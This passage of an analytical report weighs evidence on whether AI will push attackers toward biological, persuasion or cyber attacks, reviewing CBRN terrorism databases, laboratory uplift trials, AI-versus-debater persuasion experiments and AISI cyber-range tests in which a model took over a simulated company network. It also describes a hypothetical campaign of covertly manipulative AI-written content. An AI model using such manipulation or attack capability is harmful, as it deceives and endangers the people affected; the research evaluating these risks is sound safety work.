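The old methods can also let terrorists do a lot of damage for little money. Sandler cites an estimate that the 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost $400 and did $550 million of damage. AI probably couldn't have made that attack much cheaper.

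### The few who tried chemicals and germs

*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of 517 CBRN terrorism events between 1990 and 2017. Most were plots, attempts to acquire materials or other steps short of an attack. *Breaking taboos*, a study of insurgents and these weapons, counts 224 of the 517 events as actual uses. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes CBRN terrorism as extremely rare and reports that about 76% of it is chemical.

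Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a successor database that runs to 2024 and lists 593 events, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of those 284 used a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack in the database has used a toxin, a poison that is made by a living thing and, unlike a virus, cannot copy itself. By comparison, the Global Terrorism Database, from the same research centre at the University of Maryland, lists more than 200,000 terrorist attacks of all kinds since 1970.

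Binder counts 546 deaths from the agents themselves over 35 years. The true figure is probably higher, because there is too little public information to establish a death toll for 28 of the attacks. The database also uses only open sources, so it will miss plots that governments kept secret, and it leaves out purely criminal cases.

Attacks were unusually frequent in three periods, which Binder links to the cult Aum Shinrikyo (early 1990s), al-Qaeda in Iraq (2007), and its successor, the Islamic State (2014 to 2017). At least 43% of all attacks took place in or near an active insurgency, where groups tend to have more resources and a safer place to work than terrorists in hiding.

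Aum Shinrikyo was about as well placed to develop biological and chemical weapons as any terrorist group could hope to be. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that it had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and that it recruited scientists. It pursued both kinds of weapon, but nobody is known to have died from the biological ones. In its best-known attack, it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Bergen puts the death toll at 13. Earlier accounts say 12, and the toll reached 14 in 2020, when a woman left bedridden by the gas died.

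From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of bombs meant to spread chlorine. The official who ran the CIA's operations against the network told Bergen that the blasts, not the chlorine, were killing people. The Islamic State later had far greater resources, with some 30,000 fighters at its height and the ability to tax a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine devices dozens of times, and between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard gas, though much weaker than the gas used in the First World War.

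The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher, acted alone. Bergen compares him with Omar Mateen, who shot and killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. Mateen killed about ten times as many people with no training from a terrorist group.

| Attack | Attacker | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin, Tokyo, 1995 | Wealthy cult with its own scientists | 14 |
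| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Government weapons researcher | 5 |
| Guns, Orlando, 2016 | Man with no training from a terrorist group | 49 |
| Vehicle, Manhattan, 2017 | Man inspired by the Islamic State | 8 |
| Truck, New Orleans, 2025 | Islamic State supporter | 14 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because Pulse was the deadliest of many shootings, and the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since 9/11, while there have been few anthrax attacks to choose from. On average, CBRN attacks killed more people than terrorist incidents in general. Binder's 546 deaths in 284 CBRN attacks come to about 1.9 per attack. Sandler reproduces State Department figures for transnational terrorism from 1988 to 2000 that show 3,495 deaths in 5,233 incidents, or about 0.7 each. The two lists have different rules for what counts as an incident, so this doesn't prove that chemicals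 are deadlier than guns. But it does suggest that CBRN attacks have done so little harm mainly because there have been so few of them.

Not every deadly attack takes great skill. Binder found 12 individuals with criminal motives who each killed at least five people with CBRN agents. Together they killed 203 people, and only one of the 12 was known to have an advanced education. Sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and limited to crimes that involved insiders.

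### Plots that became something else

People who give up on a chemical or biological plot often try to attack by other means. Binder counts 32 plots known to have been abandoned, 12 of which led to a later conventional plot. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State dropped a planned chemical attack, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to planning a chemical attack until the police stepped in.

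This is some of the most direct evidence of substitution between conventional and unconventional weapons. The switches were mostly to conventional weapons, as we would expect if chemicals and pathogens were hard to work with. If AI had made them easier to work with, some of the 12 might have stayed with their first plan. But 32 plots in 35 years is a small number, and the database doesn't establish why each group gave up.

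Binder notes that a government might reasonably decide not to push plotters away from a CBRN attack that would probably fail, because they might turn to a bomb that would probably work. That decision becomes harder to justify as AI raises the chance that the CBRN attack succeeds.

### Hacking, and other warnings that did not come true

Glazzard and colleagues say that nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to terrorists. The word "confidently" matters because an attack that looks like terrorism may be the work of a state. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate knocked the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts. Investigators came to suspect a hacking group with links to the Russian state.

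No extremist group has used hacking to derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, although officials had expected attacks that serious. In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" and said that a hostile state or an extremist group could cause such a derailment.

This absence is harder to explain by difficulty alone than the absence of biological attacks. Criminals with modest skills have shut down hospitals and pipelines for ransom, using tools that have been on sale for years. A terrorist group with money could have hired help. Terrorists may have had other priorities, or an outage may frighten people less than a bombing does. They may also have tried and failed without anyone noticing, since a failed hack leaves much less evidence than a failed bomb.

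Warnings about biological and other weapons of mass destruction have a similar history. In December 2008, a US congressional commission concluded that, unless governments acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. The danger may still have been real, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten, and governments did spend heavily on prevention. But these forecasters seem to have repeatedly overestimated the danger.

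Acting on a false warning can be far more harmful than the threat itself. Bergen describes how the anthrax letters persuaded President Bush that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction in the United States. Vice President Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The fear grew when the CIA learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist before 9/11. The administration invaded Iraq in 2003 in the false belief that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, hundreds of times the total deaths from CBRN terrorism in Binder's database. The war also helped create al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group that built the chlorine bombs.

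### What states chose

States can hire hackers, build laboratories and field armies all at once. Lack of expertise has limited them far less than it has limited terrorists, so their choices are better evidence of what each method is good for.

Terrorists and states mostly left biology alone. The Japanese army poisoned more than 1,000 wells in Chinese villages during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union later ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. But the major powers have fought their many wars since 1945 with bullets, bombs and shells. This supports Olvera's view that germs make poor weapons for almost any practical purpose. It is weaker evidence about terrorists, because states also have to worry about treaties, their reputation and retaliation against their own cities, and a small cell with no territory has less to lose.

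In 2013 the Syrian government fired rockets filled with sarin at Ghouta, a district outside Damascus, and killed at least several hundred people. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had earlier used the same nerve agent on a crowded subway and killed 14. Aum's lower toll therefore had more to do with the cult's own limits than with sarin's.

A state may use hacking in place of military force, in support of it, or for separate reasons. In *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Texas National Security Review, 2022), the political scientists Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke argue that states mostly use the two independently because they serve different goals. States hack to spy, steal technology and influence opinion. They send armies to take territory and destroy an enemy's forces, which hackers can't do.

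Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits this fairly well. As it began, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, one of the clearest cases we have of hacking in support of force. But Russia still sent in well over 100,000 troops, and shells, missiles and, later, drones caused most of the deaths.

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid with both hacking and explosives. Russian hackers caused blackouts in December 2015 and December 2016 that lasted hours. From October 2022, Russia attacked the grid with missiles and drones, causing damage that took far longer to repair. Hacking was useful while Russia wanted to hurt Ukraine without starting an open war, but explosives were more effective once that war had begun.

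The Stuxnet computer worm, which became public in 2010 and which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear enrichment plant. Both countries still bombed Natanz in June 2025. The worm didn't remove the reason for an air strike, but it may have substituted for one temporarily by delaying the bombing for years.

Better hacking tools could therefore lead states to do more damage in peacetime without making them less likely to use missiles in war. Two or three cases can't establish this, and a much more capable attacker might be able to cause the kind of lasting damage that has so far required explosives.

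### Reading an old record when barriers fall

Bergen spends most of his article on how badly terrorists have done with these weapons, then argues that this history may no longer be a good guide. He says they failed because the barriers to entry were so high, and that AI and synthetic biology may now be lowering those barriers. He cites an August 2026 announcement by Stanford scientists that their AI program had designed 16 new viruses. None was a pathogen, and they might be used to kill harmful bacteria, but he takes them as a sign that people could one day make biological agents in a new way.

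He also argues that terrorist groups have members who could use such tools. In 2006 he and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks. More than half had been to university, most of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, and every mastermind had a degree. This supports his case less than it seems to, because if terrorists were already well educated and still failed, general scientific education was not what they lacked. AI would have to supply something that Aum's scientists couldn't, such as specialised experience or a way to avoid the hands-on work.

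Bergen finds the present alarm more credible than the one before the Iraq war because it comes from the leaders of AI companies rather than politicians. Those leaders know their own systems better than any outsider, but their companies have no special expertise in what a terrorist can do with a model's explanations.

The record is also thinner than it looks. No terrorist killed hundreds of people with a biological weapon in the 35 years from 1990 to 2024. Suppose the chance of such an attack had been the same every year, at r. The probability of getting through all 35 years without one would be

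(1 − r)³⁵

If r had been 2%, that probability would be 49%, so the absence of attacks would not have been surprising. Even at 8%, it would be about 5%. On this evidence alone, we can rule out that such attacks were very likely each year, but we cannot distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in fifty. The evidence also covers only the risk under the old barriers.

Counting past deaths can also mislead because a single attack can greatly change the total. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed just under 3,000 people, not far short of the 3,495 killed by transnational terrorism in the previous 13 years. Someone who looked only at successful attacks would have had little reason to expect this, but failed attacks were more informative. Sandler recalls that in 1994 hijackers seized an Air France plane in Algiers, intending to crash it into Paris, but French commandos killed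 them during a stop in Marseille. Similarly, Binder suggests that abandoned and failed CBRN plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do.

About 22% of the 593 events in his data involved a biological agent, and about half of those involved a toxin. That leaves roughly 65 plots or attacks with other biological agents in 35 years, or about two a year worldwide, many of them crude. If AI made each of these attempts ten times more likely to succeed and inspired no new ones, the effect would depend almost entirely on how close they had been to succeeding, and most were probably not close at all.

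There is also some evidence about what happens when barriers partly fall. After 2000, reading and writing DNA became vastly cheaper, and scientific papers and advice became much easier to find online. Over the same period, Binder finds, CBRN events generally declined, with occasional surges, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. If cost and information had been the main obstacles, attempts should have risen. Either few people wanted these weapons, or the obstacles that mattered, such as the need for hands-on laboratory skill, had barely changed. If the second explanation is right, a sharp rise could still come later, as the chain-of-steps model predicts.

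Dynamite is an older example of a powerful weapon that did become easy to use. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and by the 1880s Irish republicans were bombing London with it. Anarchists across Europe took it up in the 1890s. Attackers also kept using older methods. An anarchist stabbed the president of France to death in 1894, and another shot the president of the United States in 1901. Dynamite suited these groups because they already wanted to attack rulers and public buildings and be seen doing it, while a pathogen would suit far fewer groups.

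The largest gap in the data is people who never tried. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic in 1995 but saw that it was hopeless and did nothing wouldn't appear in any database, so the record doesn't show whether bioterrorism has been rare because people lacked the means or because they lacked interest.

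## Experiments on AI help with biological work

Experiments can provide some evidence on whether people lack the means for a biological attack, but not on whether they want to carry one out. Most compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. AI makes a large difference on written and computer-based tasks, but the largest laboratory trial, which used AI models from mid-2025, found no clear benefit.

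### The case for biology

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI shifts threats toward biology. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect AI to guide small groups through designing a lethal pathogen, obtaining materials and spreading it. Almost anyone who wanted to do harm could then do work that used to take specialist knowledge and resources. Because pathogens copy themselves, AI could do far more harm by helping people spread disease than by giving them the same amount of help with bombs. Defenders would have to develop a treatment while the disease spread, and many viruses still have no cure.

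Amodei argues that people who want to kill on a huge scale rarely have the biological expertise to do it, and he fears that AI will supply it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes him: "Renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people." He thinks there may be many such people. He also worries that trained biologists could use AI to do more damage than they could alone.

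Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Aum Shinrikyo as their example of what a small group can do, and describe the cult as having limited expertise. But Aum had recruited scientists and still failed with biology, so the example fits poorly with the view that the cult failed for lack of knowledge. Hendrycks and his co-authors also point out that some AI systems already beat experts on virology tests, though how much that matters depends on what the tests measure.

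### Plans and test scores

The earliest experiments dealt with planning. Chan and colleagues trace the debate to a classroom exercise at MIT, in which chatbots took only an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest how someone might acquire them. The exercise did not show whether a search engine would have done as well.

In January 2024 the think tank RAND published a red-team study, in which teams played attackers and planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. OpenAI got a similar result in a study of 100 participants, where access to GPT-4 brought at most a mild improvement over the internet, too small to distinguish from chance. Walsh (2024) warned against treating such findings as conclusive and noted that RAND had recruited just 15 groups of three. With so few groups, only a very large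 effect would be distinguishable from ordinary differences between teams. Both studies are now mostly of historical interest because the models they tested are about three years old.

Scores on knowledge tests have risen quickly since then. The best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The leading model in the original test scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists who answered questions in their own fields. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists.

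In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without biological training could use this knowledge. They compared novices who had access to several AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. On the virology test, novices without AI scored 5.1% and those with it scored 27.7%, slightly above the experts.

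These scores are hard to interpret because test-taker must pick out exactly the true statements from a list of four to ten to get a question right. If every question had five statements and a person judged each one independently, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get a whole question right only 22% of the time, because 0.74⁵ is about 0.22. The last column of this table applies the same assumptions to each group.

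| Who took the test | Whole questions right | Implied share of statements right |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% | 55% |
| Expert virologists | 22% | 74% |
| Novices with AI | 28% | 77% |
| Leading AI model in the original test, alone | 44% | 85% |
| Latest AI models in May 2026, alone | 55–61% | 89–91% |

On this reading, the experts knew much more than a score of 22% suggests, and novices without AI did little better than chance. The models still outperformed the experts, making mistakes on roughly one statement in ten, compared with about one in four for the experts. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues as they would in a real laboratory.

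Scores from different developers may not be comparable either. Hindustan Times describes a test with 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 279 and uses only the 107 that do not require images. The report also cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

Across all eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. They describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is a ratio of odds. AI-assisted novices beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores for comparison.

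AI made no clear difference on one exercise, a long virology design problem. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%, a gap that could be due to chance. All the participants had received the key scientific paper beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, much of AI's help on the other exercises came from finding the right information. This result is less reliable than the others because a prompt was missing a section and the models refused some requests.

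The novices using AI often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. Participants were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time. An attacker in that position would have a plan with serious errors and no good way to find them.

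Only ten people took the written tests in this study, each alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 did the coding and design tasks. Some had experience evaluating AI models, so although they were novices in biology, they may have had practice getting answers from a chatbot.

### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in a laboratory rather than at a computer. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

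Participants attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. They received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

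Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure of success as completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is a null result, meaning that chance could easily produce a difference this large between the groups. AI may still have had an effect. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut a novice's chances of success to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

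The range is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that about 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and would have failed to detect a tripling about a quarter of the time.

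Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. This is fairly good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold improvement per task with mid-2025 models, but the true improvement could still be nothing, 40% or 100%.

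Small gains could compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of the three core tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise nearly threefold. But the same statistical model's estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial gives no sign that the gains compounded. With only nine successes in total, it could hardly have shown whether they did. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in its post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

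AI did seem to help people get started. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and met that standard. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. With more than eight weeks, someone might have turned this early progress into a finished product.

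A real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and the participants practised separate tasks rather than one continuous project. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that the trial used a virus simpler than influenza and left out deployment. So even if AI had helped the participants much more, most of the steps in an attack would have remained untested.

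### Bad hands or bad advice

The models did far better on written questions than their users did in the laboratory. A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the trial could use o3, but nearly all of them failed.

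One explanation is that the work requires tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone than by reading instructions. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

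The results for individual tasks fit this explanation badly. Growing cells is a delicate skill that people normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it even without AI, and AI seemed to help. The models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, even though that task depends more on planning which pieces and materials to use, which seems like something a chatbot should be good at. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

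In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, including on choices that the earlier models got wrong.

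How long the trial's result stays reassuring depends largely on why the novices failed. If they were clumsy, a better chatbot won't help them much, but if the chatbot misled them, newer models may already do so less. Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that the advice improved, but not that novices who follow it succeed. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested people with 2026 models. Repeating Hong's experiment with those models would be very informative, but the risk could grow considerably before anyone does so.

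Automation could also reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reported that GPT-5 had run 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a target protein by 40%. Chan and colleagues describe another system that combined AI with a two-armed robot and grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Both are legitimate research projects with expensive equipment and specialist staff. An attacker would still need access to such a laboratory and would have to hide the work's purpose from its operators.

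Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than a complete beginner, because they can ask more precise questions and spot more bad answers. They cite junior researchers who successfully used an AI system for planning gene-editing experiments. Hong's trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but its participants all had too little experience for the trial to reveal much about this.

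### What AI companies report

AI companies also test their own models before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found that earlier Claude models notably improved people's planning for how to acquire biological weapons. This contributed to the company's decision in May 2025 to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Previous studies of this kind were very small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

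Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions during 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than finding that the models would help. A company can reach that point because its model has become dangerous, or merely because the model now passes every test that used to provide reassurance. Strengthening safeguards is sensible in either case, but the decision is poor evidence of how much the models would help.

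Anthropic made a stronger claim in June 2026 in the system card (safety document) it published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These are Anthropic's findings about its own product, and outsiders have limited means of checking them.

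"Well-resourced" suggests states and wealthy organisations rather than the lone amateur in Amodei's warning. States have mostly avoided biological weapons for reasons other than a lack of skill, so more skill may not change their choices much. A wealthy group that wants such weapons, as Aum did, is more worrying. Such groups have been very rare, but a single one might be enough to do serious harm.

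### Viruses designed by AI

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from large collections of proteins or DNA and propose new ones, whereas chatbots mostly explain biology that people already know. The 16 viruses that Bergen took as a sign of what might come began as designs from such tools. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of these models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete virus genomes, and the 16 viruses infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*.

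These viruses, called bacteriophages or phages, infect bacteria, not people. The researchers based their designs on a very small, well-studied phage whose genome has about 5,400 letters of DNA. The genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 is more than five times as long. Chan and colleagues describe the designs as substantially new, but also cite work by Black and colleagues that found Evo 2 produces viable phages only within a narrow range of close relatives of known ones. Other researchers have found that long sequences from Evo 2 do not properly reproduce the large-scale organisation of natural genomes.

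Chan and colleagues distinguish five achievements: improving an existing sequence, designing one working protein, writing a whole genome, making a living virus and making a harmful one. The phage work got as far as making a living virus. To cause a catastrophe in humans, a virus would also need to multiply in human cells, spread from person to person, cause serious illness and evade the immune system. As of their September 2026 review, no published study had shown an AI-designed novel human pathogen that worked in experiments.

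Testing is probably a bigger obstacle than design. The phage researchers could check each candidate on a dish of bacteria and discard the failures. An attacker has no comparable way to test whether a new virus spreads between people without releasing it. A known pathogen avoids much of this uncertainty, so a small group might have little use for a design tool. States with advanced laboratories and animal testing could make more use of such a tool.

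AI-enabled biological tools would be hard to keep away from determined users. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 of them in 76 countries. The survey team examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source, so anyone could download them. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people out of its training data, but other researchers later showed that this precaution was not enough on its own to prevent misuse.

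### Uplift and the choice of weapon

In the formula N × P × H, these experiments all bear on P, the probability that an attempt succeeds. None of them measures N, the number of people who try. Hong's participants grew cells for hourly pay and the offer of a bonus for finishing, so their behavior does not show whether people who want to hurt others would choose biology over a gun.

None of the studies described here compared uplift across types of weapon. RAND, Zhang and Hong each compared people with and without AI on the same biological tasks. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing even the biological studies, because some are written tests and others are laboratory work. Comparing a score on a virology test with a score on a hacking exercise would be even harder.

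We can't tell whether AI shifts attackers from bombs to biology without comparing how much it helps with each. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the chance that a biological attack succeeds from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the chance that a bombing succeeds from 40% to 60%. If the two attacks cost the same, an attacker without AI would prefer the biological attack only if they valued its success more than 400 times as much as a successful bombing. With AI, that threshold falls to 200. If AI didn't help with bombings, it would fall to about 133. A trial that measured only AI's help with biological attacks would show the same threefold increase in both cases, even if it were perfectly accurate.

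## Tests of AI in persuasion and cyberattack

Mid-2025 AI models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, but AI has done much better in tests of persuasion and hacking. Models have out-argued champion debaters, and by December 2026 two models could take over a simulated company network that experts had built to be secure. Changing an opinion or breaching a network doesn't injure anyone by itself, so these results are evidence of a shift away from physical weapons only if attackers can use persuasion and hacking to cause physical harm, or to get something else they want as much.

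### A weapon nobody notices

*Killer Apps* makes the boldest case for a shift to information, describing a hypothetical attack in which AI harms a society without any physical damage. The attacker would send tailored content to thousands of people and steer each of them very slightly, until the combined effect was serious. The inspiration is a 1944 sabotage manual by American intelligence officers, which encouraged people in enemy territory to be obstructive in ordinary ways, such as holding unnecessary meetings or misfiling papers.

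Manipulation of this kind works only if AI can produce the content, the content affects people without making them suspicious, and the small effects add up. *Killer Apps* tests only the first condition. GPT-4, a model from 2023, rewrote emails and comments in computer code so that they were misleading or confusing but looked ordinary. The paper did not test whether readers noticed the changes or worked more slowly because of them. It also acknowledges that there were no known cases of anyone doing this deliberately.

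Successful sabotage of this kind would look like ordinary confusion, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence against the idea, and confusion is not evidence that sabotage is happening. The need for secrecy would also deter many attackers. Terrorist groups usually want the public to know they have struck, though a state preparing for war might prefer that its enemy never find out.

### AI against champion debaters

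There is much better evidence that AI can change people's minds in open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political, which shows how much the ratings would have changed without an attempt to persuade them.

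The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

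| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people by about 13 points, and its lead over every group was statistically significant. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than AI.

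For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and spent eight hours using a tool that let them argue with the AI model and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write short messages at human speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was, human or AI.

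Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. This helps propagandists, who don't need to find true claims that support their message. The result gives less support to the idea of subtle steering in *Killer Apps*, because presenting someone with many arguments for a quarter of an hour is not subtle.

The fourth experiment measured a real action, though a very small one. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

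The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

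### Resistance and attention

The experiments answer part of Glazzard and colleagues' objection that people filter propaganda through their existing beliefs and have little attention to spare. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. AI was also clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups. Existing beliefs are therefore a weaker defence than the objection suggests, at least on British policy questions. People may hold much more firmly to the belief that they shouldn't kill their neighbours, and none of these experiments tested beliefs of that kind.

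Glazzard and colleagues also suspected that followers would lose respect for a group whose messages came from a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Followers of a religious movement might react differently, however.

The experiments do not show whether a campaign could hold people's attention, because the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour. Suppose a campaign targets a million people and gets 1% of them to have a conversation like the ones in the study. A 13-point shift in those 10,000 people would move the average of the million by 0.13 points, and by about 0.02 points several months later. An advertisement that reached half of the million and shifted each viewer by only half a point would move the average by 0.25 points. Reach can therefore matter more than persuasiveness, as Hackenburg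 and colleagues also argue about mass persuasion in general.

However, millions of people already talk to chatbots every day, so whoever controls a popular one would not have to compete for attention in the same way. Repeated conversations might also keep the effect from fading, but nobody has tested this. The experiments also did not have two AI models argue opposite sides with the same person, though we would expect this in an election where every party can afford a model.

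### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or AI models can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses ranges because a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines, while shorter tests examine one skill at a time. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

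AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16 steps. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also solved a second range that the earlier one had failed to solve, Cooling Tower, which imitates a network connected to industrial equipment.

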